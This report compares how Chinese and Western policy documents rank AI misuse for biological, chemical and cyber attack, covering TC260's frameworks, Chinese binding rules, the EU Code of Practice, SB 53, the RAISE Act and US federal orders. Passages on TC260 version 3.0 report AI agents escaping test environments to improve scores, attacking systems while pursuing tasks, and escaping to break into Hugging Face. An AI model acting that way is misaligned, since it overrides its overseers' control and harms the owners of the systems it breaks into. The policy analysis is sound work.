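# AI misuse for biological, chemical and cyber attack: shared and differing priorities in Chinese and Western policy

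## What is being compared, and what is a shared threat model?

Chinese and Western officials could agree that AI must not help terrorists make biological weapons, and their policy documents contain similar warnings about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. "Western" here mainly means the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, which also differ among themselves. It is an open question whether the similar wording in Chinese and Western documents reflects concern about the same threats.

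Governments could sign the same statement about AI misuse in good faith and still find each other's measures irrelevant to the threats they have in mind. One government might be thinking of a lone amateur who asks a commercial chatbot why his cell cultures keep dying. It would rely on the company that runs the chatbot, which can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious conversations and close the account. Another might be thinking of an extremist group with a trained microbiologist, who downloads a model and runs it on the group's own computers. No company sees those conversations, so this government would rather keep weapons knowledge out of the training data and control who can buy pathogens and laboratory equipment. A third might worry mostly about a rival state's weapons programme and want inspections under a treaty.

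### The basic terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. It excludes accidents and harm that a system causes by itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls misuse "malicious use". The report is a survey of the evidence, and its contributors include the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi.

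CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. Chinese lists can differ slightly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a risk catalogue from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, refers to "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles", which adds missiles and omits radiological material.

Uplift is what an amateur gains from AI beyond what other available tools, such as a search engine and a library, already provide. If a textbook explains a step equally well, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the chatbot's answer looks. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model. Bengio and colleagues explain that these studies often use harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because real weapons work could break laws or treaties. The studies therefore don't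 measure exactly what governments want to know.

Much of this knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both good and harmful purposes. A program that finds flaws in software helps a defender to repair them and an attacker to break in. The same is true of help with virology experiments. Any restriction therefore also hinders people who mean no harm.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection. Developers publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their rules for testing their most capable models and acting on the results. In 2025 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection because it could not rule out that the model had reached a chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold, although it had no definitive evidence of this.

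Safeguards are measures a developer uses to make misuse harder, such as filtered training data, refusals, monitoring and account bans. Most of these depend on the developer controlling the model. A developer loses that control by releasing the model's weights openly, because anyone can then download these parameters, run the model privately and modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that models with open weights currently lack effective safeguards against misuse.

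### One Chinese word for safety and security

The central term in Chinese official writing on this subject is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain this in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, their translation of a draft Chinese standard, and choose between the two English words case by case.

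Translators differ over whether to render the Chinese word as "safety" or "security", so English titles are inconsistent. The TC260 catalogue is usually called the "AI Safety Governance Framework", but the law firm Haynes Boone used "security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. For another TC260 draft, the Chinese drafters supplied an English title containing "security", but CSET chose "safety" for its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), because it judged that the text mostly concerns unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. Stanford's DigiChina project had used "security" in *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019). A reader relying on such titles might conclude that Chinese attention moved from security in 2019 to safety in 2024, although the Chinese word had not changed.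 Some translators, such as Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, print both words with a slash.

The confusion also arises when English is translated into Chinese. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and crime. If a Chinese translator uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", the change disappears. Zhao (2026) uses this example in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* to argue that Chinese engineers should adopt a separate word, *anbao*, for security. Zhao borrows the distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety covers harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security covers harm that the surroundings do to the system.

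Misuse is hard to classify as either safety or security. When a terrorist gets weapons advice from a chatbot, the harm comes from the system, as with safety, but a hostile person is behind it, as with security. English-language experts also disagree on where to put it. CSET's division by intent would make it a security matter, while Bengio and colleagues include malicious misuse in their definition of AI safety and reserve "security" for resistance to hacking and leaks. In Chinese, *anquan* can refer to either AI-enabled cyber offence (using AI to break into computers) or the security of AI systems (protecting models and data from theft or tampering), without any indication of which the writer means.

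*Anquan* can also cover censorship, a meaning with no close Western counterpart. CSET's editors note that the generative AI draft primarily aims to stop content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and the draft's list of risks opens with violations of "socialist core values". But the word can also refer to threats unrelated to censorship. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for oversight of AI *anquan*. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, noted that the clause appeared in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity and directly after cybersecurity, while generated content was covered in another section. He concluded from this that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though which ones remained unclear. The title of a Chinese document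 is therefore poor evidence of its subject, which has to be judged from the risks the document lists.

### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model is an account of how someone would do harm with AI and what would prevent it. It has five parts:

1. **The attacker.** This may be a non-state actor, meaning an individual, criminal group or terrorist group that does not act for a government, or it may be a state programme. Skill matters as much as allegiance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts attackers into tiers, from people who can only type prompts up to people who can alter a model's weights.
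2. **What AI adds.** This is the uplift for that particular attacker. Experts still dispute whether AI chiefly makes trained people faster or lets novices do what they could not do before.
3. **The route to harm.** A recipe kills nobody. The attacker must still obtain materials and equipment, carry out difficult procedures and release the result. A cyberattack has its own chain, from scouting the target through exploiting a flaw to stealing data or destroying systems, and AI may help at some links and not at others.
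4. **The victim.** It could be a city's population, a hospital network, a foreign ministry or, in a good deal of Chinese writing, the stability of the state.
5. **The remedy.** Someone has to act, whether a developer, a regulator, a DNA supplier or a group of states under a treaty.

Two governments share a threat model to the extent that they define these parts the same way. Partial overlap can still be useful, because governments that agree on the attacker and the route can at least compare test results, even if they disagree about the remedy. If they disagree about the attacker, they will probably disagree about most of the rest, because uplift and remedy both depend on who is asking the chatbot for help.

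Many published texts do not answer all five questions, in the West as much as in China. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10 per cent for its published risk models. The company had written that a model might give "material uplift" to CBRN actors, but had not set out step by step how that uplift would lead to harm. Capability thresholds have a related weakness, because they cover only what a model can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that analysis based on them often misses the attacker's behaviour, the target and the precise path to harm. Two developers with identical thresholds could therefore be guarding against different attackers.

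### How to read a ranking where there are no numbers

Governments rarely publish a figure for how much they fear something, so a reader has to infer it from other signs.

The easiest signs of priority to check are where a risk appears in a text and how much space it gets. Sheehan's reading of the plenum decision shows how much the surrounding clauses can reveal about a clause. But position can mislead, because drafters often group risks by type rather than severity, and labels can mislead too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly in China with foreign contributors, is unusual in ranking risks openly, and it puts "Misuse and Criminal Risks" among the most pressing. However, its glossary lists the "proliferation of dangerous capabilities" under catastrophic risks, a category whose triggers it describes as poorly understood, so the high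 rank for misuse does not necessarily extend to weapons.

A threshold is better evidence, because somebody had to decide in advance how much ability is too much. A required test is better still, because it takes staff and time, and its questions show what the regulator wants to know. China has a testing duty more specific than many in the West. Under a standard in force since November 2025, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) reports that the questions must address 31 risks, and that the list begins with political speech that violates core socialist values.

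A legal duty adds an outside party who can enforce it. Perhaps the most telling sign is what a government or company accepts giving up, whether by delaying a release, leaving useful biological data out of training, or turning away honest security researchers. Both sides worry about such sacrifices. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", while Bengio and colleagues warn that broad limits on cyber tools could slow defenders and weaken national security.

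A bare mention is the weakest sign that a government prioritises a risk. It obliges nobody to act, and may be made for reasons that have little to do with the danger. China joined the United States and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, but the declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials also wanted to avoid exclusion from international rule-making. Even a mention in law may not add any obligation. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law creates no new legal requirements. A mention is weaker still when it is part of a long list. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 of the TC260 catalogue and ask how the Party ranks them.

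Still, a mention can lead to firmer measures. Four months after TC260 published its first catalogue, it issued a draft plan for technical standards to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Silence is harder to interpret because governments often classify what they know about AI and weapons, especially when the suspects are states. A public text with little on the subject may therefore reflect either secrecy or indifference.

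### Who writes the documents, and who can bind anyone

| Body | What it is | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI | Yes. It issues regulations, and developers must file models with it before public launch |
| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity, under the CAC | Not alone, but its standards bite when the CAC applies them |
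| CAICT | Think tank under China's industry ministry | No |
| Ministry of State Security | China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service | Yes, in espionage and state-security cases; it does not write the AI rules |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-affiliated laboratory that builds and tests models | No |
| Concordia AI | Independent Chinese social enterprise for AI safety | No |
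| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models | Yes, under the EU AI Act, with fines |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Testing and standards centre in the Commerce Department | No. It works with developers by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government research and testing body | No |

TC260 is the hardest of these to place. Its risk catalogue is not binding, but the CAC guided the work. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy. The catalogue therefore deserves more weight than a think-tank paper and less than a regulation. Comparing it with the EU AI Act would not show that Europe cares more, because the catalogue is guidance and the Act is law.

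The opposite caution applies to Concordia AI, whose papers are good evidence of what some Chinese specialists think but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state will require. Concordia AI writes in English as well as Chinese and works with developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), for example, brought together its staff and staff from the Chinese model-maker Z.AI.

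## How do Chinese government documents rank AI misuse risks?

No single document ranks AI misuse risks for the whole Chinese state. The closest thing to a national list is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has rewritten every September since 2024. The 2025 version warns in detail about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the 2026 version opens with automated cyberattacks. The binding rules for developers concern political content far more than these weapons or cyberattacks.

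### Weapons in versions 1.0 and 2.0

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 already warned that AI could help people without expert training to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it could automate cyberattacks. TC260 also asked developers not to train models on sensitive data about such weapons. It wrote the framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an annex from a European standards project in China.

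Version 2.0, from September 2025, kept the request about training data and explained the danger behind it, which TC260 called "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here "loss of control" means that weapons knowledge spreads beyond the few people who hold it, whereas the phrase usually means that an AI system escapes human command.

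According to the reasoning quoted by China Daily, models learn from broad datasets that may contain basic knowledge about these weapons, and some can also fetch outside documents while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Extremists or terrorists could use such systems to gain know-how and even to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" the weapons, which would undermine existing controls.

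TC260 describes an attacker, what AI adds and a rough route to harm, which is a fuller threat model than many policy texts offer. But its remedy of removing weapons data from training doesn't address documents that a model retrieves later, even though TC260 had just named retrieval as part of the problem. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. If they are right, filtering can remove only some of that knowledge.

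The treatment of open-source models has a similar gap. TC260 warned that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", but its proposed countermeasure was to better assess how security flaws spread from a base model to models built on it. That would help a company that inherits a defect, but it would not hinder a criminal who modifies a model on purpose.

There are still reasons to take the weapons passage seriously. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote a Chinese explainer of version 2.0 that names extreme risks, including AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, as one of the most important updates. Version 2.0's acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei alongside government-linked technical bodies, so some of the firms that would have to filter the data took part in the work.

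Sheehan and Singer also think TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience, which would make it stronger evidence of what Chinese regulators fear than a text written for foreign diplomats. TC260 launched version 2.0 at China's own cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was only a week away. This isn't conclusive, since TC260 published an official English translation at the same time and cited a diplomatic initiative as the framework's origin.

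### Cyberattack in version 3.0

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, again at the opening of cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and lists the new dangers this brings, starting with cyberattacks. AI has made these attacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and TC260 expects this to reshape the contest between attackers and defenders. The preface then lists cyber risks spreading into the physical world, followed by AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

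Cyberattack also has its own section in the catalogue of risks, with three entries:

- **Spread of attack ability.** An attacker can give orders in ordinary language, carry out a complex attack and even build autonomous cyber weapons.
- **Lagging defences.** Protection based on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may stop working. The drafters add that uneven AI development upsets the balance of cyber capabilities, which sounds more like a worry about rival countries than about criminals.
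- **Autonomous attacks.** An agent, meaning an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, may break rules while pursuing a legitimate task, form its own plan to attack a computer system and carry it out. In a severe case this could cause widespread damage without warning.

The entry on agents that attack a system to finish an innocent task falls outside the usual definition of misuse, because there is no malicious user. Yet it is the one entry with an explanatory box, which reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken out of test environments. Another box mentions models that escaped isolation to improve their test scores and then broke into real outside systems.

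They may have had a recent case in mind. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts. The prominence of cyberattack in version 3.0 therefore reflects two fears, of attackers with better tools and of tools that attack by themselves. (Attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data, appear separately among the technology's inherent risks.)

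The document gives AI agents even more space than hacking. The section on agents comes before the one on cyberattack, and the Chinese text has a nine-page appendix on them. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the closer attention to agents as the main change.

The catalogue also lists the risk of losing supplies of chips and software, which it attributes to "individual countries" using technological monopolies and export controls. No American government would put this risk on such a list. The catalogue classes it as an inherent security risk, alongside flaws in hardware and software components.

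### Where version 3.0 leaves weapons

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons do not appear in version 3.0's preface, five governing principles or list of inherent risks. The entries on training data, where a reader might expect them, cover problems such as bias, unclear sources, poor labelling and leaks of personal information. The three cyber entries do not mention them either. If version 3.0 keeps the warning from version 2.0, it appears later, among the remaining application risks or the wider social risks, and its wording may have changed.

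TC260 may still be interested in biological risks even if they appear near the back. On 10 September 2026, four days before the release, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran an issue headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" ("AIxBio" means the combination of AI and biology). Version 3.0 also calls for research into shared guidelines for "catastrophic" AI risks, though that passage does not specify which catastrophes.

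The 2026 preface suggests that TC260 most wanted readers to notice cyberattacks, agents and loss of control. It is little evidence of how serious TC260 considers a biological attack to be, because a preface about the past year's changes naturally focuses on dangers that have changed.

### How TC260 grades a risk

The framework has a grading system, which serves a different purpose from a ranking. TC260 added it in version 2.0, based on three factors: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 uses almost the same factors, now called level of intelligence, application scenario and scale of application. Appendix 1 covers the principles of grading, and the grade should determine how strong the countermeasures are. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state media outlet CNR, presents this matching of measures to grades as one of the main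 changes in version 3.0.

These factors help a regulator decide how closely to supervise a product, but they work less well for assessing misuse risk. Suppose one company runs a homework assistant with a hundred million users, and another offers a specialised biology model to a few hundred laboratories. The homework assistant scores far higher on scale, but the biology model could be much more useful to someone who wants to make a toxin. Intended use is also a poor guide, because an attacker uses the product in a way its developer never intended.

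The level of intelligence is the only criterion that comes close to measuring uplift. A regulator could correct for this by treating biology as a sensitive field regardless of the number of users. TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt the system to their own needs.

The system is slowly becoming a technical standard. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risks. In April 2026, according to AI Safety in China, it still listed grading AI applications among its priorities for the year, along with agent safety and guardrails. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's new AI safety working group. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", so the standards could still come to cover weapons as a frontier risk.

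### CAICT's priority list

In November 2025, CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, explicitly ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, which presumably means how far the technology behind the risk has developed. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave loss of control medium-low priority and did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

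The criteria largely explain the score for loss of control. AI escaping human control would presumably rank near the top on severity alone, but likelihood and maturity lower its score because the danger in 2025 depended largely on abilities that AI systems had not yet shown. This method favours harms that are already happening, and its results can go out of date as soon as the technology advances.

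CAICT does not explain why CBRN is missing. The omission is harder to interpret than a low score, which would have shown that CAICT had considered the danger and discounted it. One possibility is that CAICT thought the subject belonged to other ministries. The subject was not taboo, since the government discussed AI and weapons in an arms control white paper that same month.

The intended readers may matter more. CAICT writes largely for companies that build and use AI, and a company installing a call-centre chatbot has little use for a chapter on chemical weapons. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT argues that industry needs a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of AI development, and it offers firms a framework for action.

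The ranking is therefore decent evidence of what CAICT, an industry adviser, thought urgent in late 2025, but not of what the Chinese leadership fears. Within eight months, China's president was speaking publicly about the danger that CAICT had ranked near the bottom.

### What Xi Jinping and Chen Yixin said

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. It compiled the memo to show that China is willing to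 cooperate, and its choice of quotations reflects that aim.

The standards committee's version 3.0, published two months after Xi's speech, repeats his list in the same order in its fifth principle: laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response, the prevention of abuse and malicious use, and human control. The drafters evidently treated the speech as an instruction, even though it was not law.

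Misuse appears in that list without any detail about who would misuse AI or for what. Translation adds to the vagueness, because in version 3.0 TC260 uses three Chinese words where an English writer might use only "misuse". *Wuyong* (误用) is mistaken use, *lanyong* (滥用) is abuse or excessive use, and *eyong* (恶用) is malicious use. The principle that matches Xi's speech contains the last two. An English reader may take "misuse" in a Chinese statement to mean terrorism, while a Chinese official may also mean a company deploying facial recognition too freely.

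Xi raised the issue again in Washington in September, calling for China and the United States to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). In November he again called for cooperation on safety, while President Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

State Security Minister Chen Yixin was much more specific, writing in a government outlet on 13 September 2026 that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which essential services depend. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, paraphrased him as naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security.

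In its weapons passage, TC260 could ask Chinese developers to filter their training data. Chen's concern implies better defence at home instead, because a Chinese minister has no authority over Anthropic. His focus also fits his position, since an intelligence chief would naturally look first at foreign capabilities. Reuters' paraphrase leaves unclear whether he expected the attacker to be a government or a criminal group.

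His article appeared the day before TC260 released version 3.0, in which it expressed concern about an uneven balance of cyber power. The two texts may reflect a shared official view, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### What the binding rules require

None of these documents is binding on developers, whose duties come from other texts. However, Wen notes that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark.

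| Rule | What it requires | How it bears on weapons and hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | No detailed duties for developers | Does not address use of AI for cyberattacks |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Lawful content from services open to the public | Forbid promotion of terrorism and content that endangers national security; no specific duty on weapons knowledge or malicious code |
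| Filing before public launch | A safety assessment, submitted to the CAC | Depends on what the assessment tests |
| Standard for generative AI services (2025) | A test bank covering 31 content and service risks | No separate category for weapons or hacking |

The Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal authority of these texts but requires the least. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that its AI clause gives later rules a basis in statute. AI Safety in China noted that the clause does not mention the use of AI for cyberattacks. Breaking into computers was already a crime in China, with or without AI, but the clause does not require developers to make that crime harder to commit.

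The generative AI measures require developers to ensure that any service open to the public in mainland China upholds "core socialist values" and does not produce content that incites subversion of state power or separatism, promotes terrorism or spreads ethnic hatred. The ban on promoting terrorism does not explicitly cover explaining how to culture a pathogen. A regulator could probably stretch the wording on national security to cover such an explanation, but the measures give developers no guidance on which biological or chemical knowledge to withhold.

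A developer must submit a safety assessment if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation, meaning that it could influence or organise the public. Frontier safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The Chinese requirement would therefore cover a mediocre chatbot with a large audience but might never cover a highly capable biology model for professional laboratories.

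Developers prepare for filing with the test bank described in the standard. Its 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight of them, about a quarter, belong to the group on core socialist values, which includes political subversion, terrorism and extremism. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services, but do not single out weapons or hacking.

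Sheehan and Singer judge that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The wording of the measures and the condition that triggers filing support this view.

Rules written to control speech may still give some protection against weapons misuse. To pass the filing process, a developer has to build filters, train its model to refuse and test whether the refusals work. It could extend these measures to questions about toxins with little extra effort. The regulator already reviews models before launch and could use that review to demand the extension. But these rules govern services offered to the public, so they do little about a person who runs a downloaded model in private.

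Chinese officials see gaps in the testing. When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needed regular professional tests, according to the state broadcaster CNR. He wanted them to check for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. The first two concern attacks on AI systems, while stronger guardrails would help against all kinds of misuse.

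Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had been slow to add binding law since its rules on generative AI. The CAC can still regulate firmly when it chooses. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later regulation that sets requirements for AI companions, services that simulate personal relationships. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines under which developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. This could limit some automated hacking, although the risks listed in the guidelines are data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control".

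A general AI law could turn TC260's request to keep weapons data out of training, which is currently only advice, into an obligation. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and a senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that research on a broader law was speeding up, but the government has not published a draft. One proposal, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require licences for high-risk AI activities and set separate duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend.

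## How do Western governments rank AI misuse risks?

The European Union has the kind of general AI law that China is still considering, and its rules put biological, chemical and cyber misuse in the same top group of risks. California and New York also regulate all three, though they define cyber harm more narrowly. The US federal government tests for all three by agreement with developers, but the threshold it introduced in 2026 depends only on a model's hacking ability. The United Kingdom also tests for all three, without requiring developers to take part.

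### The EU's four compulsory risks

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

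Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) for the European Commission. According to CSET, providers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code does not rank the four risks, but including CBRN threats and cyber offence in such a short list shows that it prioritises them. Version 2.0 of TC260's catalogue, by comparison, lists nearly thirty risks.

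The Code covers AI that makes it easier for malicious people to get started with weapons or hacking, and AI that lets them do more damage with either. It therefore covers misuse by both novices and experts, but providers must decide for themselves which attackers to plan for.

The procedure is the same for a pathogen as for malware. As AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, the provider decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, measures the risk from its model and compares the two. If a new model is good at troubleshooting virus cultures, for example, the provider might block such questions, test the model again and repeat until the risk falls within its limit. The provider records its general rules in a Framework and their application to each model in a Model Report.

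Because providers set their own limits, two companies could release models with different biological abilities and both comply with the Code. They have less freedom in how they assess risk, because signatories agree to use "at least the state of the art" unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Without that exception, a provider can't rely on old test questions once better tests exist.

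The Act's obligations are binding but the Code is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), so a provider may show in some other way that it meets the law. The obligations entered into force on 2 August 2025 and apply from August 2026, subject to transitional measures, according to the law firm Kennedys. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission also gained the power in August 2026 to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

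By December 2026, the Commission could punish a provider for failing to assess whether a new model helps with weapons or hacking, but not merely for departing from the Code. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York put numbers on catastrophe

California's legislators put a number on the harm they wanted to prevent. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

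- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's law treats weapons and hacking differently. A chatbot only has to help a terrorist make a nerve agent for the definition to apply. But the cyber clause appears not to cover a criminal gang that uses a model to write malware and directs every step of a $2 billion attack itself, because humans supervised the attack. The clause would cover the gang if it released an AI agent and left it to work alone. The clause is therefore closer to TC260's entry on agents that attack by themselves than to ordinary misuse.

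SB 53 also contains a rough test of uplift. The law exempts information from a model if a person could find it in "substantially similar form" in a source other than a foundation model. This covers a chatbot that repeats a textbook. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a chatbot that combines steps from twenty papers into a single procedure, which may be the help a novice needs.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies qualify. The law does not usually cover specialised biology models, because it applies only to models trained on broad data for general use. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats general-purpose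 models, which SB 53 covers, as a separate part of prevention from biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers and protection of model weights. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The state does not set the thresholds or approve the tests, and the law gives it no power to stop a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just large enough to qualify as a large developer.

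Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A company that catches a user seeking help with a pathogen and closes the account does not have to tell the state, so officials may learn little about attempted misuse.

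New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It therefore has the same gap for cyberattacks that people direct. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

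New York will require faster incident reporting than California but will be looser in other respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and that the final text dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections. California does protect whistleblowers. New York will also have a dedicated office for the law in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to Davis Polk, this office will be able to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own.

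### Federal policy in the United States

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of it concerns speeding up AI development, but it has separate sections on biosecurity and on national security risks from frontier models. The biosecurity section warns that AI could help malicious people synthesise harmful pathogens. Its main remedy is directed at federally funded institutions rather than AI companies. These institutions should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

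Under the other section, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is to work with developers to evaluate models for dangers such as cyberattacks and CBRN or explosive weapons. The plan is a policy statement and does not oblige any developer to submit a model.

CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CAISI has also tested Chinese models.

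In June 2026 President Trump told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". His instructions are in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, so a model that was very good at designing toxins but poor at hacking would not qualify.

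The order calls on officials to design a voluntary scheme in which the developer of a covered model gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could start repairing weaknesses early. The order rules out using the scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers.

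This shows that the White House thought hacking needed a new threshold. CAISI's work still covers weapons, so the administration has not necessarily lost interest in them. TC260 made a similar shift towards hacking in version 3.0 three months later.

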